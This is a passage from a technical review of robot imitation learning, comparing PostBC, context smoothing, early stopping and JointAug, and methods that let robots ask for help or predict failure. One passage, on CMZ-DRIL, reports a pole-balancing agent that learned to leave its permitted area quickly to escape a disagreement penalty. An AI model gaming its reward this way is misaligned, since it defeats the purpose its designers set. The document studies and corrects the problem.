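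On Lift, a value function trained only on the cloned policy's attempts ranked PostBC's wider range of actions well. The mechanism is different in Proposition 2's bandit, where a value function trained the same way could not rank the missing arms. A likely reason is that PostBC's actions are mostly small variations on recorded ones, so a network can estimate their value from similar movements, while the bandit's arms have no such similarity.

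The 29.4% is harder to explain. Wagenmaker and colleagues attribute PostBC's advantage to its wider range of actions at test time, but a narrow range would not by itself lower success. If the value function had ranked the cloned policy's candidates at random, the robot would in effect have taken one ordinary sample from that policy, and success would have stayed near 71%. A drop of about 40 points means that the value function systematically ranked worse candidates higher. It was trained on PostBC's attempts, and its errors may have been larger than the real differences between the cloned policy's nearly identical actions.

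Lift is also the task where exploration could help least, because the cloned policy already succeeded in most attempts. In the second Libero scene, the cloned policy succeeded in about one attempt in nine, so the collected data would contain far fewer successes, and the swap test might have given a different result.

Dong and colleagues tested a different way of broadening the collected attempts. They trained several policies on the same demonstrations, pooled their attempts, and used the pool to pretrain the value function for a single policy. With the total number of attempts fixed, finetuning generally improved as they added policies, and was best with five extra policies. On six simulated tasks, three of them from Robomimic, finetuning performance was on average 26% higher than with a value function pretrained in the usual way.

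That looks like a benefit from exploration, but it does not contradict the swap test. Dong and colleagues finetuned with EXPO, an algorithm that also considers slightly edited copies of the policy's actions. The edits already widen the choice of actions at test time, so the method may instead have needed better data for the value function. They also pooled only 20 to 200 attempts, and a mixture of policies should matter more when attempts are few. Their results do support one premise of PostBC, because samples from a single policy clustered tightly, while those from three separately trained policies spread out much more.

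### Ensemble size, noise weight and amount of data

Wagenmaker and colleagues varied PostBC's two main settings on Lift, finetuning with DSRL. A hundred regressors worked best, but the number made little difference unless it was very small or very large. The noise weight α also had little effect over a broad range, but when it was too large, success fell both before and after finetuning. Setting α to 1 usually worked well.

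The harm from a very large ensemble suggests that the code does not divide the covariance sum by the number of regressors. With the division, adding regressors would only make the estimate more accurate, whereas without it they would also add noise. However, one set of curves on one task is not enough to be sure.

The amount of data mattered more. On Square with DSRL, PostBC finetuned about equally well at every dataset size tested, while cloning and uniform noise did much worse with few demonstrations. At 50 demonstrations, all three did equally well. Wagenmaker and colleagues expected this, because with enough data the regressors agree and PostBC becomes nearly the same as cloning.

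That explanation fits the Best-of-N results less well. With 300 demonstrations of Square, six times as many, PostBC was still 7.6 points ahead of cloning after 1,000 attempts, though only 2.4 points ahead after 2,000. On Can, also with 300 demonstrations, PostBC led cloning by 7.6 points after 2,000 attempts, and uniform noise led it by 5.5. Uncertainty about the demonstrator should be low with that many demonstrations, and uniform noise did nearly as well as PostBC, so the benefit there probably comes from having any variety at all among the candidates. DSRL may need less added variety. Its policies also output four actions at a time, while the Best-of-N policies on Robomimic output one, so the finetuning method is not the only difference between the two sets of results.

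Wagenmaker and colleagues also mapped where the Libero policies moved the arm. When the task was to open a drawer and put a bowl in it, PostBC's movements spread out most around the bowl, where the task is hardest to get right. The policy with uniform noise also interacted with a plate unrelated to the task. These maps illustrate the intended behaviour but do not measure how much of the improvement it caused.

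### The real arm

On the WidowX arm, Wagenmaker and colleagues recorded 100 attempts per policy and task, and tested each policy in 20 trials before and after Best-of-N.

| Task | Cloning, before | Cloning, after | PostBC, before | PostBC, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put corn in pot | 3/20 | 5/20 | 7/20 | 13/20 |
| Pick up banana | 2/20 | 10/20 | 4/20 | 16/20 |

PostBC did better in every comparison. If the two finetuned policies were equally good, a gap at least as large as the one for corn would occur by chance in about one in 40 comparisons, and a gap at least as large as the one for the banana in about one in ten.

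Before finetuning, PostBC already led cloning by four successes on corn and two on the banana, which accounts for part of its final leads of eight and six. The early difference on corn, 7 against 3, could easily be luck, since equally good policies would differ by that much about a quarter of the time. But PostBC also gained more during finetuning, adding six successes on corn and twelve on the banana, while cloning added two and eight.

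More trials of the same two policies would reduce the uncertainty about those policies, but not about the method. Training again on the same ten demonstrations, or on ten new ones, could produce a policy that fails in different places.

Reporting the best finetuning settings also inflates the final scores. Wagenmaker and colleagues tried several numbers of candidates and several training lengths for the value function, and reported the best result for each approach. On the corn task, for example, they trained the value function for 400,000 steps for cloning and 700,000 for PostBC. With 20 trials and a true success rate of 50%, the best of three equally good settings would score about nine percentage points too high on average. They selected settings for both approaches this way, so the inflation affects the absolute scores more than the gap between cloning and PostBC.

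### Tuning, training runs and missing comparisons

The simulated results have a similar problem. Wagenmaker and colleagues swept the same finetuning settings for every method and kept the best, which is fair for those settings. But PostBC has additional settings (the number of regressors, how long they are trained and the noise weight), all of which differ between experiments. Uniform noise has only its size to tune, and ordinary cloning has no noise to tune. If the reported scores came from the same evaluations used to choose the settings, PostBC had the most chances of a lucky result. This could matter on Can and Square, where the margins are a few points, but it is unlikely to account for the 27-point margin on Libero.

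However, the Libero results come from few training runs. The main text lists three seeds, but according to the appendix, the Best-of-N results average only two pretraining runs per method, and the DSRL results average three. With two runs, the standard error is half the difference between them. If the reported errors measure variation between runs, PostBC's two runs scored about 62% and 65%, and the two with uniform noise scored about 45% and 50%. The gap between the methods is large compared with that variation, but two runs don't reliably predict how a third would score. The agreement across kitchen scenes is weaker evidence than it seems, because one policy performs all 16 tasks, so an unusually good training run could raise the scores in every scene.

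No baseline acts directly from an ensemble or uses dropout, so the experiments do not show whether PostBC's separate noise step is better than simpler ways of using the same uncertainty. Another useful control would keep PostBC's noise covariances but shuffle them among the recorded states. The policy would then train on noise with the same mixture of sizes and directions, but at the wrong states. If it finetuned just as well, the regressors' disagreement would not be the reason for the gain.

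Wagenmaker and colleagues also did not test a cloned policy from earlier in training, although Sun and colleagues showed that cloned policies can lose breadth late in training. For one simulated task with 200 demonstrations, Sun and colleagues found the best balance between breadth and reliability after 350 passes through the data. Wagenmaker and colleagues trained their Robomimic policies for 3,000 passes. The two setups differ too much for a direct comparison, but some of the cloned policies may have been well past their broadest point. Stopping earlier requires no extra training, so this test would be the most useful one for anyone deciding whether to train an ensemble.

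### Tests by other groups and on larger models

The paper by Wagenmaker and colleagues was a spotlight at ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. Other groups' results have been more mixed than the paper's.

Sun and colleagues ran the closest thing to a replication, training PostBC on five tasks from MimicGen, another robot simulator, with 200 demonstrations each. Late in training, PostBC had a higher rate of success within ten tries than ordinary cloning, which confirms that it preserves breadth. But on some tasks it lowered the success rate of single attempts. Sun and colleagues think this is probably because a perturbed action may no longer suit the recorded observation. For instance, if the gripper has to enter a narrow gap, the perturbed movement misses the gap, which is still in the same place in the recorded image.

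This conflicts with the claim that PostBC preserves pretrained performance, at least as a general rule. In Wagenmaker and colleagues' simulations, PostBC's success before finetuning was never more than 1.3 points below cloning's, but they had tuned α for those tasks, and they saw the same kind of drop when α was too large. Chew Chia and colleagues, who did not tune α, found a much larger drop on their box-unloading task. Sun and colleagues did not finetune their PostBC policies, so their study does not show whether the extra breadth would have made up for the lost reliability.

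They also tried a related method on π0.5, a large robot model that takes camera images and written instructions, training it on 65 simulated kitchen tasks with 100 demonstrations each. They took an intermediate snapshot of the policy instead of training an ensemble, and sampled several actions from it at each training observation. The spread of those samples served as the noise, so they did not have to tune the noise's size. They then continued training on the perturbed actions. The chance of succeeding at least once in many tries held up, while single-attempt success kept improving.

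After finetuning on demonstrations of the target tasks, this model performed about as well as the intermediate snapshot finetuned the same way. The noise therefore prevented the harm of training too long but did not produce a better starting point than stopping early. The test is only indirect evidence about PostBC, because a policy's own spread includes demonstrator randomness as well as epistemic uncertainty, and the finetuning used demonstrations instead of rewards.

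*TMRL* tests π0, the predecessor of π0.5, on real robots but leaves PostBC out of those tests. It gives two reasons: PostBC had performed much like ordinary cloning in the paper's own simulations, and using it would have required training an ensemble and then retraining the large model on the perturbed actions. None of these studies finetunes a large robot model with rewards after PostBC training.

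Wagenmaker and colleagues leave language models as an open question. The method would need changes there because Gaussian noise cannot turn one word into another. The closest equivalent would be to replace some recorded words during training with alternatives that are plausible under an ensemble of language models, more often where the models' predictions differ more. In a long text, each replacement would also have to fit the words that follow it. Sun and colleagues describe the same difficulty when actions are perturbed but images are left unchanged.

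## Other ways to keep a cloned policy broad

PostBC perturbs the recorded actions but not the observations. The main alternatives perturb the observations, stop training earlier, or generate new observations and actions together, and none of them estimates a posterior over the demonstrator's policy.

### Adding noise to the policy's inputs

*TMRL* introduces *context smoothing*, where the context is whatever the policy receives, such as camera images, positions and instructions. For each recorded pair (s, a), the training program picks a random noise level t and replaces the input s by

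$$\tilde s=\sqrt{m_t}\,s+\sqrt{1-m_t}\,\varepsilon,$$

where ε is standard Gaussian noise and m_t falls from 1 at level zero to almost 0 at the highest level. The policy receives s̃ and t, and learns to produce the recorded action, which stays as it was. At level zero this is ordinary cloning. At the highest level the input carries almost no information, so the policy draws from all the recorded actions, whatever the situation.

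At levels in between, the policy borrows actions from similar situations. If the network fitted its training data exactly, the probability of the action from recording i would be proportional to

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert\tilde s-\sqrt{m_t}\,s_i\rVert^2}{2(1-m_t)}\right).$$

Suppose there are only two recordings, a nudge and a lift, and their inputs are one unit apart. In the situation where the demonstrator nudged, the robot lifts about 10% of the time at m = 0.9 and about 40% of the time at m = 0.5. If the inputs were three units apart, it would lift only 10% of the time at m = 0.5.

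PostBC would only vary the recorded nudge, whereas context smoothing can produce a lift. In *TMRL*'s maze and cube tests, each action was a sequence of 50 steps, so the robot borrowed a whole coherent movement. But that movement may be wrong for the situation, and context smoothing cannot supply an action that is not in the data.

*TMRL* proves that the policy's behaviour in two situations becomes more alike as the noise grows. For Gaussian noise of size σ, the share of probability that must move to turn one action distribution into the other is at most

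$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert w\rVert}{\sigma}\,\lVert s-s'\rVert,$$

where w is a standard Gaussian vector with as many entries as the input. For an input of a thousand numbers, the average length of w is about 32, so the bound is informative only if σ is more than 32 times the distance between the situations. Comparing the distributions of the two noisy inputs directly gives a much sharper bound of about 0.4‖s − s′‖/σ, whatever the number of entries. Neither bound guarantees demonstrator action coverage. That depends on whether the demonstrator took the missing action in some similar situation.

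During finetuning, a second policy chooses the starting noise for each action sequence, as in DSRL, but here it also chooses t. In one real-robot task, the arm had to put a sausage in a pot, but the pretrained policy almost always reached for a carrot instead. After finetuning, the second policy chose a high noise level at the start, which let the arm reach for the sausage. It lowered the level once the arm was holding something, because the pretrained policy usually put whatever the arm held into the pot.

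*TMRL* compares context smoothing with PostBC on the maze and cube tasks. The test before finetuning measured how often at least one of K attempts succeeded, with the smoothed policy's noise level fixed. The smoothed policy beat ordinary cloning and PostBC at every K on both tasks, and the other two never succeeded on the cube. After finetuning, the smoothed policy succeeded nearly 100% of the time on both tasks. This rate was 14% higher than the best competing method's in the maze and 200% higher on the cube.

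Context smoothing also did well in tests without PostBC. It was the only method that learned to succeed on a long simulated household task. On three real-robot tasks, it reached near-perfect success within an hour of practice, while DSRL on an ordinary cloned policy barely learned.

These results are good evidence for context smoothing when the robot faces an unfamiliar goal. They are weaker evidence about familiar situations with few demonstrations, which PostBC is meant for. In the finetuning comparison, only context smoothing's second policy could adjust the amount of variety from moment to moment. The fixed-level test shows that this was not context smoothing's only advantage.

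Sun and colleagues tested context smoothing on five simulated MimicGen tasks, with goals like those in the demonstrations, and found that it did not keep the policy broad. Although they tuned the maximum noise level for each task, success within ten tries often fell late in training, and single-try success tended to fall too. They suggest that their image encoder, trained from scratch, may place images close together even when they call for different actions. *TMRL*'s image-based policies used the internal descriptions of a large pretrained model, which may group situations more sensibly. Sun and colleagues also ran the finished policy at noise level zero, so it never borrowed actions as the method intends. Their test therefore shows only that training on noisy inputs doesn't by itself keep the noise-free policy broad.

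Borrowing can also produce unsafe actions. On the real robots, this happened near the highest noise level, so *TMRL* capped the level at 60% of its range on a WidowX arm and 10% on a Franka arm.

### Stopping before the policy narrows

A cheaper approach is to use an earlier snapshot of an ordinary cloned policy. Sun and colleagues call the chance of succeeding within k tries from the same start *pass@k*. If a single attempt from start c succeeds with probability q(c), then

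$$\text{pass@}k=\mathbb{E}_c\bigl[1-(1-q(c))^k\bigr],$$

where the average is over starts. Pass@1 is the ordinary success rate.

Suppose a policy succeeds 50% of the time from one start and 10% of the time from another. Its pass@1 is 0.30 and its pass@10 is about 0.83. After more training, it succeeds 70% of the time from the first start and never from the second. Pass@1 rises to 0.35, but pass@10 drops to 0.50.

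The same shift explains why success within k tries peaked early in Sun and colleagues' training runs when k was large. The larger k was, the earlier the peak came. On a simulated threading task, they ran each snapshot of the policy 32 times from each of 500 starts. Late snapshots succeeded on most attempts from more of the starts than earlier ones did, but also failed every attempt from more of them.

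The narrowing appeared in networks of 24 million to a billion parameters and with every learning-rate schedule tested. Smaller learning rates delayed it, but also delayed the gains in single-try success. Using 500 demonstrations instead of 200 generally weakened the narrowing, as expected if the policy is memorising a small dataset.

They also traced most of it to the end of the denoising process. For one pair of snapshots, they replaced the late policy's weights with the early policy's for only the last two of ten denoising steps. This restored most of the early policy's advantage in pass@10 and lowered pass@1. PostBC probably acts at the same stage, because noise in the training actions stops the policy from fitting details finer than the noise.

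The table gives fuller results for retraining on successful attempts from either a selected earlier snapshot or the final one. Sun and colleagues also trained value functions on all the attempts, including failures, and tested how often the functions ranked pairs of actions correctly.

| Measure | Threading, selected | Threading, final | Mug cleanup, selected | Mug cleanup, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
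| Retrained policy, pass@1 | 0.371 | 0.321 | 0.558 | 0.502 |
| Retrained policy, pass@32 | 0.886 | 0.812 | 0.914 | 0.866 |
| Value function, pairs ranked correctly | 0.534 | 0.521 | 0.589 | 0.547 |

The selected snapshot did better on every measure, although the value functions were not much better than chance (0.5). The "correct" ranking was uncertain because it came from only 16 simulated attempts per action, which may partly explain the value functions' low scores.

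The advantage also held with an algorithm that changes all of the policy's weights during RL finetuning, where the selected snapshot led on four of five tasks.

### Choosing the snapshot without running the robot

Measuring pass@k on a real robot takes many attempts from identical starts. Sun and colleagues instead select a snapshot using demonstrations kept out of training. At each observation in these demonstrations, they sample many actions and compute each one's squared error from the demonstrator's action. They sort the errors at each observation, then average each quantile across observations. The low quantiles measure how close the policy's best samples come to the demonstrator's action, and the high quantiles measure how far off its worst samples are. The low quantiles improve early in training and then get worse, while the high ones keep improving.

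Let Q_τ(u) be the average error of snapshot τ at quantile u. The rule rescales its logarithm so that the best snapshot scores 0 and the worst scores 1:

$$r_\tau(u)=\frac{\log Q_\tau(u)-\min_{\tau'}\log Q_{\tau'}(u)}{\max_{\tau'}\log Q_{\tau'}(u)-\min_{\tau'}\log Q_{\tau'}(u)}.$$

Each snapshot then gets a coverage score, its average r over quantiles below one half, and a reliability score, its average r over quantiles above one half. The rule compares snapshots by the worse of their two scores and picks the one where it is lowest. Using only the smallest error among many samples picks a snapshot from too early in training, because a robot needs good actions throughout an episode, and one good sample among many at each step isn't enough.

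For threading, the rule chose the snapshot after 350 of 800 passes through the data, which Sun and colleagues would also have chosen from the full set of pass@k results. They also tested the rule on a real arm pushing a T-shaped block, with 680 demonstrations for training and 60 held out. There, the rule chose the snapshot from pass 46 of about 200. Over 20 starting positions, that snapshot beat the final one by 10 percentage points on single attempts and by 20 points, or only four starting positions, within five attempts.

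Stopping early applies one stopping time to every state, which is a drawback because long training does more harm where similar examples are scarce. The policy may start memorising a rare manoeuvre before it has mastered a common one. PostBC can add noise to the rare manoeuvre while training continues on the common one.

### Generating observations and actions together

Sun and colleagues also propose *JointAug*, which allows longer training. It first trains a diffusion model on the demonstrations to generate training pairs, each containing two camera images, the state of the arm and a sequence of actions. Newly generated pairs then make up half of every batch used to train the policy. Because the model generates the images and actions together, the actions should suit the images, whereas PostBC can perturb actions so that they no longer do.

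The generator can also memorise the demonstrations. To limit this, they compare its actions with the training demonstrations and with held-out ones. They take a snapshot of the generator when its actions first become closer to the training demonstrations than to the held-out ones, take four more at intervals of 100 passes, and mix samples from all five.

On the five MimicGen tasks, JointAug had higher pass@10 than PostBC and ordinary cloning. Its pass@1 was at least as high as ordinary cloning's, while PostBC's was sometimes lower. The largest gain came on a harder assembly task with 500 demonstrations, which has no reported PostBC result. JointAug reached a pass@10 of about 0.8, while ordinary cloning stayed below 0.1. After RL finetuning, JointAug's policy succeeded more than 80% of the time, and the policy from ordinary cloning almost never did.

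In their comparison, Sun and colleagues ran PostBC with 20 regressors, a diagonal covariance and a noise weight of 2 on all five tasks, which may have been too much noise for some of them. Better settings might have narrowed the gap in reliability, but they wouldn't have made the recorded image match the perturbed action.

### When breadth gets in the way

More variety does not always improve finetuning. *From Prior to Pro* (Sun and Song, 2026) introduced DICE-RL, which keeps the pretrained policy fixed and learns a small correction to each of its actions. Sun and Song varied the source and number of demonstrations and the length of pretraining, then compared how well the policies finetuned.

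They describe a pretrained policy by two main quantities. *Good-mode coverage* is the share of its sampled actions whose estimated value reaches a set fraction of the demonstration's return from that state. *Bad-mode entropy* measures how spread out the remaining actions are. The idea is that a small correction can fix a mistake the policy makes the same way each time, but scattered mistakes need many different corrections.

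On Transport, a simulated task from Robomimic, demonstrations from several people of mixed skill gave a better pretrained policy than demonstrations from proficient operators, with higher good-mode coverage. But that policy's poor actions were more varied, and it finetuned less well. Across different lengths of training, intermediate snapshots finetuned best. They still produced many good actions, and their poor actions were less varied than at the start of training. On Transport, finetuning was also faster and final success higher as the number of demonstrations rose from 50 to 150.

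These are correlations from a few simulated tasks. The value estimates also come from a learned value function, so the two quantities are more useful for explaining a result than for choosing a policy before finetuning.

Sun and Song's work suggests a possible drawback of posterior noise. Adding noise to a good recorded action can replace one reliable action with many slightly different failures. Best-of-N can discard these failures if its value function scores them low, but they may be harder to handle for a method that has to correct each action. Sun and Song did not test PostBC, so whether this happens in practice is unknown.

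### Uncertainty or only variety

Epistemic uncertainty should shrink as recordings accumulate, but the variety that context smoothing adds at a fixed noise level need not. In the example with a nudge and a lift, the robot borrows the lift 40% of the time at m = 0.5. With a hundred recordings of each, it would still do so 40% of the time, despite far more evidence that the demonstrator nudges in one situation and lifts in the other. With a hundred nudges and only one lift, it would borrow the lift about 1% of the time. The added variety therefore depends on how common one situation is relative to similar ones, not on the total amount of evidence.

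During finetuning, rewards determine how much variety context smoothing adds. That can be more useful than a measure of uncertainty, because the robot needs variety where its usual action fails, not everywhere the demonstrator's behaviour is unclear. But this means the chosen noise level doesn't show how well the demonstrations cover a situation.

An early snapshot's spread reflects both the demonstrator's real variety and what the network has not yet learned. JointAug's generated pairs imitate the overall distribution of the demonstrations, so they are most common where there are already many recordings. Both methods may help more where data are scarce, because memorisation does the most harm there. However, neither method computes how uncertain the demonstrator's behaviour is.

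The extra policies that Dong and colleagues used to collect attempts more closely resemble posterior samples, because each was trained with a different random seed or on a different part of the data, and each ran complete attempts. The differences between these policies could be used to measure epistemic uncertainty, though Dong and colleagues did not do this.

### A comparison on equal terms

No study has finetuned policies from all these methods on the same tasks. The methods also differ in what they need:

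| Method | Extra training | Main choice to make | Effect of more recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| PostBC | An ensemble of regressors | Noise weight | Less added noise as the regressors agree |
| Context smoothing | No extra network before finetuning | Range of noise levels | No change at a fixed level if all situations gain in proportion |
| Early stopping | None | Stopping time | Less narrowing late in training |
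| JointAug | A generator of images and actions | Which generator snapshots to use | Generated pairs closer to the demonstrator's real behaviour |

A comparison on equal data would have to count held-out demonstrations, because early stopping and JointAug use them to make choices, while PostBC can train on every demonstration. This matters little with hundreds of demonstrations, but the corn task has only ten, so holding out even two would remove a fifth of the data. One fair procedure is to give every method the same ten demonstrations and choose how many to hold out for each method separately.

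A comparison at equal compute would have to count tuning and the retraining of large models. For the WidowX tasks, *TMRL* trained a context-smoothed version of π0 for 20 hours on two high-end GPUs. JointAug generates images throughout policy training, using 100 denoising steps for each new pair. A team that stopped an ordinary policy early could use the time saved for more training runs or more practice on the robot.

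The finetuning algorithm should also have the same control over each method. A version of PostBC could take its noise weight as an input, as context smoothing does with its noise level. Training would cover a range of weights, and a second policy could then raise or lower the weight during an episode. This would show whether context smoothing did better in *TMRL*'s finetuning tests because it borrows actions or because its amount of variety can be adjusted.

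A comparison of these methods would need to include both familiar situations with few demonstrations, where Wagenmaker and colleagues found PostBC's clearest gains with DSRL, and goals outside the data, where context smoothing did best. Each method should start from its own best snapshot. PostBC can be combined with early stopping, so the comparison should also include a PostBC policy stopped early. This could show whether posterior noise adds any benefit when the policy isn't overtrained.

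## Using disagreement to ask for help or hold back

A posterior over demonstrators can also make a robot more cautious. The robot then acts alone only where the plausible demonstrators agree, and otherwise asks for help or avoids the situation.

### The lowest probability any candidate gives

In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda develop this idea for situations that never restart. One of their examples is a program that imitates a sales representative who emails clients, where nobody can reset a damaged relationship. The program can ask the demonstrator to choose the next action at any time.

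The imitator is a program that starts with a list of candidate demonstrator policies and a prior weight for each. The list may be infinite, and a policy may depend on the history h, which is everything that has happened so far. The imitator updates the weights using only the demonstrator's choices, not its own actions.

At each step, the imitator sorts the policies by posterior weight. It keeps a policy if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that policy and all those ranked above it. Each action then gets the lowest probability that any kept policy gives it, and the imitator asks the demonstrator with the probability left over:

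$$\pi^{\text{im}}(a\mid h)=\min_{\pi\in K(h)}\pi(a\mid h),\qquad q(h)=1-\sum_a\pi^{\text{im}}(a\mid h),$$

where K(h) is the set of kept policies and q(h) is the probability of asking.

In the example of the corn against the pot, suppose there are three candidate demonstrators, who nudge the corn with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 and otherwise lift it straight up. Each has a prior weight of 1/3, and α is 0.05. Suppose also that the demonstrator nudges every time the imitator asks.

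| Nudges seen | Candidates kept | Imitator nudges | Imitator lifts | Imitator asks | Posterior mean policy lifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.9, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.20 |
| 6 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.11 |

After two nudges, the three candidates have posterior weights of 0.757, 0.234 and 0.009. The imitator drops the third because its weight is below 0.05. It then takes each action with the lower of the probabilities that the two remaining candidates give it, which is 0.5 for nudging and 0.1 for lifting. It asks for help with the remaining probability of 0.4.

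If the demonstrator nudges 90% of the time, the imitator's own chance of lifting never exceeds the demonstrator's 10%. The demonstrator may also choose to lift when the imitator asks for help, which brings the total chance of a lift at the first step to 18%. The posterior mean policy would lift half the time.

The rule can also go wrong. A demonstrator who nudges half the time will nudge six times in a row with probability 1/64. If that happens, the imitator keeps only the 0.9 candidate and stops asking. It learns only by asking, so it never corrects the mistake.

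### What the guarantees cover

Cohen and colleagues assume that the true demonstrator policy is on the list, with prior weight w. The probability that the imitator ever drops it is at most α/w, which is 0.15 in the example. A smaller α lowers this risk, but the imitator keeps more candidates and asks for help more often.

They limit the asking with the bound

$$\mathbb{E}\sum_{t}q_t^{3}\;\le\;\frac{A}{\alpha^{3}}\Bigl(\frac{24}{w}+12\Bigr),$$

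where A is the number of actions and q_t is the probability of asking at step t. The cube comes from two sources. The proof limits the total *squared* disagreement among the kept policies over the choices that the imitator observes, and the imitator observes a choice only with probability q_t. Since the sum is finite, the probability of asking shrinks towards zero. The questions need not stop, though, and the bound allows on the order of t^(2/3) of them in the first t steps.

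The bound is very loose. In the example, its right-hand side is about 1.3 million, while the expected sum is about 1.9 if the demonstrator always nudges. No term of the sum can exceed 1, so the bound is trivially true for the first 1.3 million steps.

The guarantee about unlikely events starts from the minimum rule. While the true policy is among those kept, the imitator's own probability for an action cannot exceed the demonstrator's. With the demonstrator's answers included, the total is at most 1 + q_t times the demonstrator's probability, and these factors approach 1 as questions become rare. Let p be the probability of some bad event within t steps if the demonstrator acted throughout, and let s be the right-hand side of the bound on asking. The probability that the event happens under the imitator, with the true policy never dropped, is at most

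$$\frac{t^2s}{\Bigl(\log\frac{t^2s}{27p}-3\log\log\bigl(1+\frac{t^{2/3}s^{1/3}}{3p^{1/3}}\bigr)\Bigr)^{3}}.$$

This bound goes to zero as p does, but only as fast as 1/(log(1/p))³. For the three candidates and a thousand steps, it falls below 1 only when p is under about 10^(−4,800). In that example, a better bound of about 10^301 times p follows from the fact that each factor is at most 2. The chance of dropping the true policy, which is at most α/w, must be added. The theorem therefore shows that events the demonstrator makes sufficiently unlikely stay unlikely, but it gives no usable safety margin for a real robot.

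It also assumes that an action has the same effect regardless of who chose it. A client who replies differently after noticing that a program wrote the email would violate this assumption.

In a simulation, the imitator did far better than its bounds. It made recommendations for three fussy clients of a travel agency. The 531,441 candidate policies included the true one, as the theorems require, and α was set to 10^(−14). Over 32,768 steps, the imitator asked for help about 487 times on average, and no client quit in any of 20 runs. Only about 12,300 steps called for a recommendation, so it asked for help on roughly 4% of them.

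A realistic list is much harder to handle. Cohen and colleagues suggest all programs that run in linear time, with more prior weight on shorter ones. This makes the imitator computable in principle. But a 100-bit program has a prior weight of roughly 10^(−30), α has to be smaller still, and the imitator may have to compare up to 1/α policies at every step. The programmers also have to choose α without knowing w. Letting the imitator watch the demonstrator before it takes over would usually help, because this raises the true policy's weight.

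*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) does not use the list. Its learner asks for help unless the demonstrator has taken the proposed action in a nearby state. For N steps and a state described by n numbers, "nearby" means within a distance of N^(−1/(n+1)). With 10,000 steps, this distance is 0.01 for one number but 0.32 for seven, so the test becomes much less strict as more numbers are used to describe the state.

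### Ensembles that limit what the learner does

An ensemble can replace the list of candidates, but the minimum rule does not suit networks that each output a single movement. Two networks almost never output exactly the same movement, so the lowest probability for every movement would be zero and the robot would always ask for help. Practical methods instead measure the spread of the members' movements and compare it with a threshold.

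Early versions built on DAgger, in which a demonstrator labels the states that the learner reaches. Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2017), in *DropoutDAgger*, used dropout samples to judge whether the learner could safely act. The same authors switched to an ensemble in *EnsembleDAgger* (2018). *CubeDAgger* (2025) writes their rule as two conditions, both of which must hold before the learner may act:

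$$|a-\bar a|\le\Delta\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sigma\le\sigma_{\max}.$$

Here, a is the demonstrator's action, ā is the ensemble's average action, and σ is the members' standard deviation. The demonstrator has to supply an action at every step, so the rule protects the robot during training but doesn't save the demonstrator any work. Once the demonstrator leaves, the robot can check only the second condition.

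Brantley, Sun and Henaff (2020), in *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning*, needed no further help from the demonstrator. They trained an ensemble on the recordings, then used reinforcement learning to teach a separate policy to stay where the ensemble agreed while still copying the recorded actions. This rewards the policy for returning to familiar states after it strays.

One of Brantley and colleagues' tests used an exact posterior over a table of three states. A wrong first action leads to a state that the demonstrator never visits, where a policy can keep making mistakes until the episode ends. After N demonstrations, a posterior sample chooses the wrong first action with average probability 1/(N + 2), or one in three after a single demonstration. The baseline they call behavioural cloning was one such sample. It did well on average but lost a lot in some trials. The policy that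 avoided disagreement lost little in all 500 trials, even with one demonstration and episodes of up to 500 steps.

*Continuous Mean-Zero Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning (CMZ-DRIL)* (2024) reports that a pole-balancing agent whose reward was purely a penalty for disagreement learned to leave the permitted area quickly, because that ended the penalties. CMZ-DRIL instead compares each step's disagreement with a running average, so the reward can also be positive.

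In a simulated racing game, *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning for Image-Based Continuous Control with Gaussian and Beta Policies* found large gains with a single demonstration. The best scores rose from 216 to 348 with one type of demonstrator and from 161 to 341 with another. With 20 demonstrations, the method beat the best cloned policy with the first type (802 against 758) but did worse with the second (738 against 794). The gains did not last through training. The policy that had reached 802 ended at 218, and larger ensembles did not prevent such declines. The higher scores come from snapshots chosen by the game's true score, which an imitation learner normally lacks, and each setting had only one training run.

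### When large robot policies should ask

Recent methods monitor diffusion policies and vision-language-action models (large robot models such as π0.5) while they run. PostBC provides no signal for this monitoring because it discards its ensemble after training.

A robot that asks for help when its sampled movements disagree can ask too often. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) compares the movements' outcomes. The robot samples ten action sequences, predicts the result of each with a learned model of the world, and has a vision-language model describe the results. If one result fits the instruction, the robot acts. If several might fit, it asks a question, such as which bin the person meant. It asks for physical help only when none fits. The table gives the average share of steps in which a person intervened.

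| Task | Outcome-based asking | Person decides when to step in | EnsembleDAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put cup in bin | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Insert block | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| Fit nut on peg (simulated) | 0.058 | 0.20 | 0.27 |

Yuan and colleagues count a spoken question as only one step of intervention, which helps their method. Even so, EnsembleDAgger's intervention rates are high enough to suggest that it often requested help when any of the movements its ensemble disagreed on would have worked.

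An ensemble can also ask for help too late, or not at all. In an example from *Diff-DAgger* (2024), a robot was trying to plug in a charger when it slipped. Diff-DAgger, which uses the diffusion policy's training loss to judge how unfamiliar a situation is, asked for help at 9.1 seconds. ThriftyDAgger asked at 14.7 seconds, after the robot had dropped the charger. EnsembleDAgger never asked, and the attempt timed out at 25 seconds. This is a single episode, but it shows that an ensemble's members can agree on a movement that isn't working.

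### Alarms that predict failure

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras et al., 2025) combines a test for unfamiliar observations with a measure of spread in the policy's sampled actions. It measures spread with entropy instead of variance. A policy that passes an obstacle at −1 or +1 with equal chance has a variance of 1, while a policy that picks a position uniformly between −1 and +1 has a variance of only 1/3, although it has no clear plan. Entropy ranks the two as expected. When the positions are sorted into ten equal bins, the first policy has an entropy of 1 bit and the second has 3.3 bits.

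The alarm sounded only when both signals were high. Across five tasks, it caught 91% of failures but also flagged 35% of successful attempts. Its balanced accuracy (the average of the shares of failures and successes it classified correctly) was 0.78, compared with 0.69 for the best earlier method. On average, it sounded 30% of the way through the time limit. When either signal alone could trigger it, the alarm caught every failure but also flagged 95% of successes.

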